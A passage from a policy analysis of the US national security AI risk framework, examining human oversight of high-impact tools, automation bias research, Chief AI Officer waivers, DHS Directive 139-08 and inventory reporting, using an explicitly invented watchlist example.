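The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lists the framework as a resource in its public guidance on AI risk. This directs project teams to the White House's original categories but doesn't add any from the department. A published list would have been clear evidence that a department had added categories, but the lack of one would have been harder to interpret, because the department might have decided that it needed no additions or put them all in a classified annex.

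It is also unclear whether any departmental additions have remained in force since June 2026. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance," which could include lists that departments made under the framework. But NSPM-11 also directs agencies to update their existing policies after new guidance appears, which suggests that it did not cancel every departmental document immediately.

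## Third step: putting human oversight in place

Once an agency had classed a use of AI as high-impact, or as affecting federal personnel, it had to apply twelve minimum practices. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* gave agencies until 22 April 2025 to "begin following" these practices "before using new or existing high-impact AI". On a strict reading, an agency with work outstanding on that date had to stop using the tool until it caught up or its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. But because the text said "begin following", an agency that was behind could have argued that it only needed to have started.

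Only one of the twelve practices dealt directly with human review of the AI's decisions. The others affected it indirectly, by determining how many of the AI's mistakes would reach the reviewer and how much she would know about them.

### Assessing and testing the tool

The first practice was a risk and impact assessment, which had to identify the tool's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks. The agency was also supposed to show, with figures or qualitative analysis, that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives. For a tool that scores travellers for a watchlist, the alternatives might be a larger team of analysts or a simple rule based on travel records. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency "should not" use the tool. An official who wanted to use it anyway could have pointed out that "should" is weaker than "shall" and that the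 framework gave no scale for weighing benefits against risks.

In the assessment, the agency also had to document, as far as practicable, where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, why the data suited the task, whether they covered the range of cases the tool would handle, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If it could not see a vendor's training data, it had to obtain a sufficient description of them. Measuring errors is the hard part for a watchlist, because a traveller whom officers wrongly list may never learn why, and the agency may therefore never record the false alarm as a mistake.

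The agency next had to test the AI system "in a realistic context". The text does not mention the people who would check the system's output, but the test also had to confirm that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. If the agency was relying on officers to catch the system's errors, it could not confirm this without testing the officers too.

The third practice was an evaluation by someone "not directly involved in the system's development", required only "to the extent practicable". The evaluator could work for the same agency as the developers. The framework suggested the Chief AI Officer as one candidate, although that officer's duties also included removing barriers to the agency's use of AI. The findings went to the agency's AI governance board.

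The agency also had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including by comparing the tool's accuracy across demographic groups where that applied. An average can hide large differences between groups. For example, an overall false alarm rate of 0.5% could mean a rate of 0.3% for 90% of travellers and 2.3% for the other 10%, who would then be more than seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

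### Preparing the operators and watching the tool in use

The framework required agencies to "develop processes, including training" to counter overreliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. They concluded that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, design and working procedures can all reduce it. The framework named only training, but an agency could also have changed the tool's design, for instance by hiding its score until the officer had recorded her own view.

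The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also names automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. In both the US and the EU, an inspector can easily confirm that a training course took place, but needs an experiment to find out whether it changed how people treat the machine's advice.

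The framework's requirements for operators were more exact. Operators needed training on the specific product, including its limitations and expected failure modes, and a general knowledge of how it worked in its setting. The agency had to "train and assess" them, so attendance records alone would not have been enough. Operators also needed protected channels for reporting unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate or prohibited uses.

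Four practices applied mainly after launch. The agency had to monitor and test the tool regularly, hold periodic human reviews of whether its risks and benefits had changed, and mitigate new risks "as appropriate". It also needed a process for sending the riskiest uses to senior leaders for approval, including uses that could harm the reputation or foreign policy interests of the United States. The framework set no fixed interval for these practices, so one agency could have reviewed its tools monthly and another every three years.

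The monitoring practice covered whether "current risk mitigation measures are sufficient". Human review is such a measure, so an agency that relied on reviewers had to check whether they were catching errors. It also had to give operators the results. An officer who learns that almost every flag she saw last month was false will probably read the next one differently.

### "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight"

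The central clause on human oversight required "clear human accountability" and a path for escalating decisions to senior leaders. Accountability meant that a person had to answer for each decision, so an agency could not simply attribute it to software. The clause did not contain the word "named", but accountability is hardly clear if nobody can say who is accountable. A careful agency would have written down an official's name or post for each tool. The fourth pillar supported this by requiring policies that held developers, operators and users accountable for their part in the AI's decisions. The escalation path meant that officers with doubts had to be able to raise them with senior leaders.

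The framework left much else open, including when the review had to happen. An agency could have called it oversight if an officer checked each flag before anyone acted on it, or if a supervisor looked at a sample a month later. The words "and/or" made this easier, since they allowed an agency to provide either consideration or oversight without the other. Elsewhere, the framework required departments to prepare guidelines within 270 days for using AI to make "automated determinations related to mission-critical decisions". Software was evidently expected to settle some important matters without anyone looking at each case first.

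The clause did not specify how long a review should take, as in the asylum example. It also did not require that the reviewer have the information needed to disagree, and it did not expressly give her the power to refuse. An officer who could only add a comment to the file, while the flag took effect anyway, might still have satisfied a generous reading of "human consideration".

Accountability can work against careful review. If an officer clears a flagged traveller who later commits an attack, investigators will find her name on the file. But if she confirms a false flag, the traveller misses a flight and probably never learns who made the decision. An officer who thinks about her career therefore has a reason to confirm a flag whenever she is in doubt. Making her accountable for both kinds of mistake does little good unless the agency also looks for wrongly confirmed flags.

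No single rule on timing would have suited both cyber defences that act in milliseconds and an asylum decision that takes weeks. But the White House could have required each agency to record, for each tool, when a person reviewed the output, how long they had and whether they could reject it. That would have left agencies flexible and given inspectors a record to check.

### Whether reviewers catch machine errors

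Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to AI advice in a national security setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was correct was random.

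The predicted rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% as background rose, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Both results support the framework's requirement that operators understand the particular tool as well as AI in general, although the differences are modest. Switching rates do not measure how many errors people caught, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well.

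Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

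This suggests that training may help, but does not prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. Civilians also got only 52% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while cadets got 77%. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other ways. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

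Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that stubbornness is a bigger problem than deference. That figure is doubtful, because the analysis contains 516 of the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced among the cadets (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four-ninths of them). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who then kept that answer would have counted as rejecting the advice. If so, the rates for following wrong advice are also somewhat too low, since bad advice cannot mislead a cadet who has already made the same mistake.

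Studies of face recognition come closer to the work of a border officer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The faces stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered once alone, then saw a simulated system's decision and answered again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time (six mistakes in 78 pairs).

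The system's help made people more accurate at every speed, most of all when they had the least time, but the average person with help was still less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, people's second answers were less accurate than their first. Adding these reviewers to the system would have made an agency's overall results worse. The participants were members of the public doing an online task, and an earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern too weakly to rule out chance. Real officers have more than ten seconds, though perhaps not much more, since Hua and colleagues cite passport control targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. An agency also can't assume that experienced staff would do far better. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* gives typical error rates of 10% to 20% for face matching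 in ideal conditions, even among people who do it professionally.

Even without automation bias, human reviewers can miss a facial recognition algorithm's false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, choosing the closest lookalikes at each of three security settings. They showed these pairs, mixed with some true matches, to 801 untrained reviewers. The reviewers did not see any algorithm's decision, so deference to the machine could not affect their answers. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings, which let through only the most similar faces, the ones that people also tend to confuse. Results also differed between the algorithms, although all four had comparable accuracy. An agency choosing between two equally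 accurate products should therefore ask which product's false matches its staff are better at catching.

It is less clear how far expertise protects people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still misjudged more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. These figures don't carry over directly to a hospital, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

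Other evidence is more favorable to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine recruited paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases with an AI assistant relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. It probably matters that these reviewers can check the AI's answer against documents in the file, whereas an officer looking at a threat score may have nothing comparable.

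Reviewers may follow an AI's advice even when they know the AI is flawed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between job or loan applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice. In its summary of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

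Participants' pay complicates that conclusion, because they earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI was the more accurate predictor. Some may therefore have followed it knowing that it discriminated. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A security agency that praises its staff for every threat they list should expect the same behaviour. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which the framework did not give officers either.

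People can disagree with a machine often and still review its advice poorly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode AI advice. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But in sentencing, the offender's race helped predict when judges departed from its advice, which suggests some overrides introduced a bias of their own.

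None of these experiments observed officers at work in a US national security system, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a person in the process will catch the machine's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often a particular office catches them. The office would have to measure that itself.

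### An invented example: one million travellers

An example with invented figures shows why that rate matters. Suppose a watchlist tool screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. It detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of everyone else.

The tool flags 99 threats and misses one. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 travellers, or about 5,000 harmless people. It classifies 99.5% of travellers correctly, yet only about one in 51 of the people it flags is a real threat. This happens in any search for something very rare, because even a small error rate across a very large group produces more false flags than there are real cases to find.

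Officers then review every flag. If they confirm all 99 real threats, the outcome depends on how many of the false flags they reject.

| False flags that officers reject | Harmless people still flagged | Share of remaining flags that are real threats |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 60% | about 2,000 | 5% |
| 95% | about 250 | 28% |

An excellent review leaves about 1,750 fewer people on the list than a mediocre one, but most of those who remain are still harmless. Officers would have to reject 98% of the false flags for real threats to make up half the list.

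Careful review also takes time. At ten minutes a file, about 5,100 files would take 850 hours, or a full 40-hour week for about 21 officers. If the agency has five officers and wants the work done in a week, they have less than two and a half minutes per file. Either team could have satisfied the wording of the oversight clause, because a person would have looked at every flag.

Officers may also reject correct flags. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, the officers would leave about 2,800 harmless people flagged and clear about ten of the 99 threats. Rating lessons is very different from screening travellers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an agency has to count both kinds of mistake.

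The agency could instead make the tool stricter. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.05%, or about 500 people, but the remaining cases are so difficult that officers reject only 30% of them instead of 60%. About 350 harmless people stay flagged, far fewer than the 2,000 under the looser setting, and ten-minute reviews take about 100 hours. The overall result improves, even though the lower rejection rate makes the officers look worse at their job. However, a stricter tool would probably miss more of the 100 threats, and the accountable official, not the officer reading files, should decide how many missed threats to accept.

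### Signs that review has become a formality

Time is the simplest thing to check. Most case systems record when an officer opens and closes a file, so an agency can compare the total time spent with the work the files require. If officers spend 30 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or 60, they are probably not reading them.

How often officers agree with the tool is informative only when compared with the tool's error rate. In the invented example, about 98% of flags are false, so officers who confirm nine flags in ten cannot be reviewing them properly. Officers who reject every flag would be right about 98% of the time but would let every real threat through. An inspector who sees only the officers' high accuracy could easily overlook that failure.

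A better test is to plant errors, as *EduPanel* did. The agency adds files with known answers to the queue, including some with flags it knows to be wrong, and counts how many of the wrong flags officers reject. It must also include some correct flags, so that officers cannot do well by rejecting everything, and remove the planted files before anyone acts on them. This takes more work than counting clicks, but it directly measures whether people catch the machine's mistakes. Having officers decide some files before they see the score, as suggested earlier for classifying a tool, would show how far the score changes their minds.

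Officers' written reasons are worth reading too. If an explanation only repeats the factors the tool displayed, there is no evidence that the officer considered anything else. Another warning sign is when officers record doubts but don't act on them. The experts in *EduPanel* often marked a planted error as wrong but left their own rating unchanged. They revised only 21% of ratings where the AI had erred, against 17% where it was correct. The equivalent in a watchlist office would be a file that records a sensible objection to listing a traveller who is then listed anyway.

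An inspector should also try to reject a flag. If confirming one takes a single click, while rejecting it takes a form, a supervisor's signature and an explanation to the next shift, the procedure encourages officers to agree. In an office that handles thousands of doubtful flags, a year without an escalation more likely means that officers have stopped trying than that the tool is excellent.

Finally, the inspector can ask the accountable official for the tool's current false alarm rate, the share of false flags that officers reject, and the last change made because of either number. The monitoring practice should have produced both rates. If the official has none of the three, the agency has named a responsible person, as required, but has given that person no way to know what to correct.

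## Granting waivers and holding the Chief AI Officer to account

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum practice, so the strength of the practices depended on that officer's judgement and the checks on it.

### The officer and the governance board

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* gave agencies until 23 December 2024, 60 days after its release, to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Agencies could keep an existing officer, and many already had one because Executive Order 14110 had created the role and Young's civilian memorandum had required agencies to fill it by late May 2024. The officer advised the agency head on AI and took part in senior decision-making. The framework required the officer to have suitable expertise and authority but set no minimum rank.

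By the same date, each agency had to have an AI governance board of senior officials, including those responsible for technology, privacy and civil liberties, law, budget and the agency's main mission. The Chief AI Officer chaired the board or chose its chair. The board had to meet as often as necessary to check that the agency's AI was "performing as intended", but it had no vote on waivers.

Many of the officer's duties were about promoting AI, including removing barriers to its use, recommending investments, and advocating its benefits inside the agency and to the public. The officer also had to oversee compliance, assess risks, and set up controls to keep the agency's AI within the rules. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had combined promotion and oversight before the framework. Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) reports that Eric Hysen,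 the department's first Chief AI Officer, was to promote AI while maintaining safety protocols. He was also its chief information officer.

These duties may conflict. Suppose the officer spends a year persuading her agency to buy a tool, which then fails to meet a minimum practice. If she refuses a waiver, she delays a project that people associate with her. The board was a weak check because she could evaluate the tool herself, chair the board that received her evaluation, and then waive the requirements the tool had failed to meet. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center raised a similar concern about the civilian rules in a 2024 interview with Federal News Network. He described waivers as one of two main ways for agencies to exempt themselves from the safeguards, and noted that the agencies appoint the officers who grant them.

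There is a reasonable case for combining the duties. Whoever decides on a waiver has to compare the harm of skipping a safeguard with the harm of delay. An official whose only job is to police AI has little reason to care about delay, because nobody blames her for an attack that a postponed tool would have caught. The Chief AI Officer also sees every waiver in the agency, so she can notice when one vendor's products repeatedly fail the same test. Because she alone signs the waivers, she cannot later attribute a decision to a committee.

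The Chief AI Officer's knowledge is a reason to give her a large part in waiver decisions, but it doesn't show that she should make them alone. Her knowledge would be just as useful in a recommendation to the agency's deputy head, who has less reason to defend a particular tool. An urgent waiver could take effect at once and lapse after a week unless the deputy confirmed it.

The framework held the Chief AI Officer to account for waivers mainly by having them reported to other people. It also required agencies to have oversight officials who reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy, so a civil liberties officer could object to a waiver without going through the Chief AI Officer. The head of the agency could presumably have ordered the Chief AI Officer to revoke it. The National Security Adviser received a report of each waiver, but the framework did not specify what he should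 do with it or give him an express power to cancel the waiver.

### From consultation to annual review

The Chief AI Officer could waive one or more minimum practices for "a specific AI application or component", but could not exempt a whole class of tools, such as all face recognition, or permit a prohibited use. Autonomous weapons had a separate waiver process under Directive 3000.09. It is less clear whether the officer could waive the four extra safeguards for federal personnel, because the framework calls them "practices" but lists them separately from the minimum ones.

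The officer first had to consult "civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant agency officials". Because of the "or", she could have consulted only the lawyers for the office that wanted the tool, and she did not need anyone's consent. A careful officer would have asked the civil liberties staff anyway, because those staff had to report the waiver later, but their advice is of little use if they have no time to study the system. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, an article on a DHS inspector general audit, calls for adequate staffing and funding of the department's privacy and civil rights offices.

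A waiver also required a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. A face-matching tool might pose little risk at the gate of a military base, where a guard can check an identity card, but much more in a crowd. The officer therefore could not reuse a general assessment of the product. Even to waive the requirement for a risk and impact assessment, she had to assess the risks, though perhaps in less detail.

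She then had to determine in writing that carrying out the practice would do one of three things.

A Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. For example, an agency may need to record the religion of thousands of travellers to compare a watchlist tool's accuracy across religious groups. The officer could reasonably decide that holding those records would be more dangerous than skipping the comparison.

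The Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security". This was a strict standard, since the government uses the same phrase to define Top Secret information. It might have covered a cyber tool that the agency could test realistically only on a foreign network, if the test would reveal to an adversary that the United States had access.

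The broadest ground for a waiver was an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the framework defined none of these terms. An officer who could not show exceptionally grave damage to national security could often have argued instead that a delay impeded operations, and so would rarely have needed the stricter national security ground.

A waiver could last up to a year. The Chief AI Officer could renew it, and the framework set no limit on the number of renewals. The officer had to report each grant to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the department head and the National Security Adviser within three days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The same deadlines applied to revocations.

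Under a footnote, the Secretary of Defense could combine the reports of the department's components into one, and the Director of National Intelligence could do the same for the intelligence agencies. This suggests that components had their own officers who could grant waivers, so a large department might have had several such officers. It also leaves some doubt about whether a combined report still had to arrive within three days of each waiver.

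The officer had to keep a central record of all waivers, review each one annually, and reassess it sooner if the AI's conditions or context changed significantly. She could revoke a waiver at any time but could not delegate the power to grant one, so a deputy could not sign in her absence. This rule was inconvenient, but it kept the power from passing down to managers with deadlines to meet.

### A waiver from May 2025 to May 2026

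In a hypothetical case, an agency uses a tool to score travellers for a watchlist. On 1 May 2025 a partner government warns of an attack planned for June and offers its own travel records to help find the attackers. The agency has never tested the tool on records from that country, and a realistic test would take ten weeks.

On 5 May the office that runs the tool asks for a waiver of the testing practice. The Chief AI Officer consults the civil liberties officer, who worries that the tool will mix up people whose names are spelled in several ways. The risk assessment identifies the same problem.

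On 12 May the officer signs a written determination that a ten-week delay would be an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation, because the test would end after the expected date of the attack. The waiver covers only the realistic test, and only for this partner's records. She adds two conditions that the framework did not require. Staff must compare every flag with the original record before they list anyone, and the test must begin at once. She tells the agency's leadership the same day, and her full report reaches the department head and the National Security Adviser by 15 May.

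This waiver is strong because it names the operation, gives the reason the agency cannot wait, and leaves the other practices in force. If the test ends on 21 July and the tool passes, the agency will no longer need the waiver and the officer should revoke it.

But suppose the agency moves its testers to another project in June, before the test is finished. In September the office starts using the tool on a second country's records. The waiver doesn't cover those records, so the agency has to test the tool on them or obtain another waiver. The officer should also ask why the first test is still unfinished.

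The waiver expires on 12 May 2026 unless the officer renews it. By then the original reason will no longer apply, because the expected date of the attack will have passed eleven months earlier and the agency will have had time to run a ten-week test five times. A renewal that repeats the text of May 2025 would show that she had not made a new decision. She could defend a short extension with a fixed end date if the test were nearly complete.

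The harm from the missing test has also grown. Suppose the partner's records cover 2,000 travellers a week, and the tool's false alarm rate on them is 2% instead of its usual 0.5%. The tool then wrongly flags about 300 more people than the agency expects in the first ten weeks, and about 1,560 more over a full year. Without the test, the agency may not know that anything is wrong.

### How to recognise a weak waiver

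The clause on operations allowed a waiver only if fulfilling the practice "would create" the impediment. In the hypothetical case, testing would have delayed an urgent search in May 2025. A year later, the agency's own decision to move its testers caused the delay. A lack of money for testing is a real problem, but accepting it as a ground for a waiver would let any agency avoid a practice by not funding it.

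A reviewer should look in the waiver's written determination for the name of the operation, how long it would be delayed and what would happen during the delay. A statement such as "Testing would slow the mission" includes none of these details. If the officer also waived practices that take almost no time, such as keeping a channel for operators to report problems, she probably did not consider each practice separately.

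A waiver of the human oversight practice would deserve particular suspicion. An agency could arguably have met that practice by reviewing decisions afterward, even for software that blocks a cyberattack in milliseconds. An agency that claimed such a flexible requirement impeded its operations was probably planning to let software act without anyone being accountable for the results.

Agencies could have made the operations ground more precise in their own rules, but at least one civilian agency working under similar wording had not done so. The General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, stated in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) that it had no distinct criteria for waivers. Without such criteria, a reviewer can't tell whether an agency's officer applies the same standard to a tool she favours as to one she doesn't.

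An absence of waivers is not necessarily a good sign, because an agency could avoid needing one by deciding that an independent evaluation was impracticable and skipping it, or by classing the whole use as low-impact.

A recent example of reclassification under the civilian rules comes from DHS. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection changed a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and deleted the risk management entries it had previously filled in. The tool may well be low-risk, but the agency avoided the minimum practices without having to show that any of them impeded its work. For one other downgrade in the same update, DHS did give a reason that readers can at least dispute. It described a visa database as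 an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions.

### What Congress and the public could learn

Civil liberties and privacy officers had to include every waiver, with its justification and evidence, in the reports they make under Public Law 110-53, a 2007 statute. Those reports go to the department's head and to committees of Congress, so people outside the executive branch had some chance to question a waiver. However, the officers could withhold details to protect intelligence sources and methods.

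The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and, "as appropriate", other department heads had to publish a yearly unclassified report, which only had to give the number of waivers their organisations had granted and the number still active. No such count was found for any department, though one may exist. The rule had little time to produce results, because agencies did not need waivers until the minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025, and President Trump rescinded the framework's parent memorandum less than 14 months later.

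Even a published count of waivers would have been hard to interpret. An agency with ten waivers might have let ten dangerous tools into use, or it might have honestly recorded ten minor exceptions while another agency recorded none. The number of active waivers would have become more useful after several years, because steady growth would have suggested that the officer was renewing waivers and the agency was not fixing the underlying problems.

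### The civilian waiver rule in M-25-21

M-25-21, the memorandum on civilian AI that the Executive Office of the President issued in April 2025, has a similar waiver clause. It also allows only the Chief AI Officer to grant waivers and requires a written determination based on the particular system and context. The two clauses differ mainly in the grounds for a waiver, the deadlines and what must be made public.

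| | Framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ground | The practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights "overall" |
| Operations ground | Unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations | The same |
| National security ground | Exceptionally grave damage | None |
| Whom the officer involves | Civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials" | "Other relevant officials" |
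| Duration | Up to one year, renewable | No fixed end, but the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid |
| Report outside the agency | National Security Adviser, within three days | OMB, within 30 days |
| What the public sees | Yearly totals | A summary of each waiver and its justification |

The word "overall" makes the civilian risk ground stricter than the framework's. An officer under M-25-21 has to consider the practice's combined effect on safety and rights, so a small loss of privacy would not justify skipping a test that prevents many wrongful refusals. The framework's wording, read literally, required an increase in only one kind of risk.

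The framework set a stricter time limit on waivers than M-25-21 does. A waiver ended after a year unless the Chief AI Officer acted, whereas M-25-21 requires a yearly certification but does not say that a waiver lapses without one.

Publicity matters more than either of these differences. A published justification lets a journalist or an affected person check whether the claimed impediment is real, and officers who expect this scrutiny are likely to write better reasons. Agencies have to publish these summaries only as far as law and government-wide policy allow. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB asked civilian agencies for information about waivers under the previous memorandum, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) continues this for M-25-21. Secrecy prevents national security agencies from publishing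 everything, but many could have released a sentence such as "waived operator training for 60 days during an evacuation" without endangering anyone.

M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The framework encouraged pilots, but its only comparable exemption was for controlled testing.

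The civilian rules also give the Chief AI Officer less control over the governance board. Under the framework, she chaired the board or chose who did. M-25-21, like M-24-10 before it, has a deputy secretary or equivalent chair each major agency's board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, so someone more senior leads the body that examines her work. A fact sheet of 7 April 2025, however, played down the officers' own oversight role. It recast them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", the government technology outlet MeriTalk reports. M-25-21 still requires them to oversee compliance, but an officer who held both the civilian and the national security role, as the framework allowed, would have known that the White House valued advocacy more than oversight.

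Waivers remain a routine part of the civilian system. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on AI in hiring. MeriTalk reports that agencies with high-impact hiring tools must apply the minimum practices or ask their Chief AI Officer for a waiver.

### Homeland Security's Directive 139-08

DHS has since given its Chief AI Officer a broader power than the framework or M-25-21 did. Its Directive 139-08 sets the department's rules on AI, including AI in its intelligence offices and national security systems. Randolph Alles, then the under secretary for management, signed the first version, which DHS issued on 15 January 2025.

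That version banned several uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. DHS staff could not rely on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or denials of government benefits. They could not use AI to make decisions based on "unlawful or improper consideration" of race, religion, disability and other characteristics, or to profile people improperly on those grounds. The directive also prohibited unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance, sharing data with outsiders for illegal purposes, and any other use that broke the law or government policy.

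A revised version took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, it keeps the ban on relying solely on AI but states that support functions such as translation do not breach it. The 2025 version required human oversight for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The revision requires it for high-impact uses, under a definition that refers to M-25-21. A tool that contributes to a final decision without being a principal basis for it may therefore no longer need oversight.

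The larger change is a new section that lets the Chief AI Officer waive "any requirement" of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". MeriTalk reports that the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances, and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

This last condition protects some of the bans much better than others. The officer cannot authorise unlawful discrimination or unlawful surveillance, because the law forbids both regardless of the directive. She can waive only the bans that go further than existing law, such as a ban on surveillance that is "improper" but legal, or on denying someone a benefit solely because of an AI output where no statute requires a person to decide.

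Government-wide policy also limits civilian systems more strictly. M-25-21 still requires the minimum practices for high-impact AI in those systems, and an officer who wants to skip one has to use its separate waiver process and report to OMB. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. Until June 2026, the framework's bans, including the one on letting AI make final asylum decisions, would have limited what DHS could waive in national security systems. The remaining limits come from law and from NSPM-11, which has its own exceptions for contracts.

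Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new power lets the officer lift a ban with no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The framework had addressed each of these points for waivers of minimum practices, which are a lesser matter, although its consultation clause was weak. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center argued in the same article that any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

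Her prediction is plausible but untested, since neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports that the officer has granted such a waiver. DHS could reply that it could always change the bans, and that a documented exception for one tool does less damage than repealing a rule for everyone. That reply would be stronger if DHS published its exceptions. Outsiders can compare versions of the directive when DHS changes it, as MeriTalk did, but a waiver for one tool leaves the published rule unchanged, so people may go on believing that it protects them.

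The question could arise over a contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, awarded in September 2026. FedScoop reports that ICE will pay Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. The revised directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of future behaviour. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's information office would assess whether any AI used under the contract is consistent with the directive. If that office finds a conflict, ICE can change the tool, or the department's Chief AI Officer can waive the ban.

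## Inventories, reports and evidence of compliance

The Chief AI Officer had to report each waiver. For high-impact AI that complied with the rules, the main record outside the agency was a yearly inventory.

### The yearly inventory

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required each covered agency to list its high-impact AI uses every year, including any under a waiver, and to send the list to the National Security Adviser. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing them. Department heads wrote the detailed instructions and chose the timing. The framework set no date for the first inventory and no common format, so the lists could have been hard to compare.

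An agency could have met these requirements by writing that its watchlist tool improves travel security, that it sometimes flags the wrong person, and that trained officers review the results. The entry would have been much more useful with the false alarm rate, the share of false flags that officers reject, and the date of the last test, but the inventory rule did not require these details.

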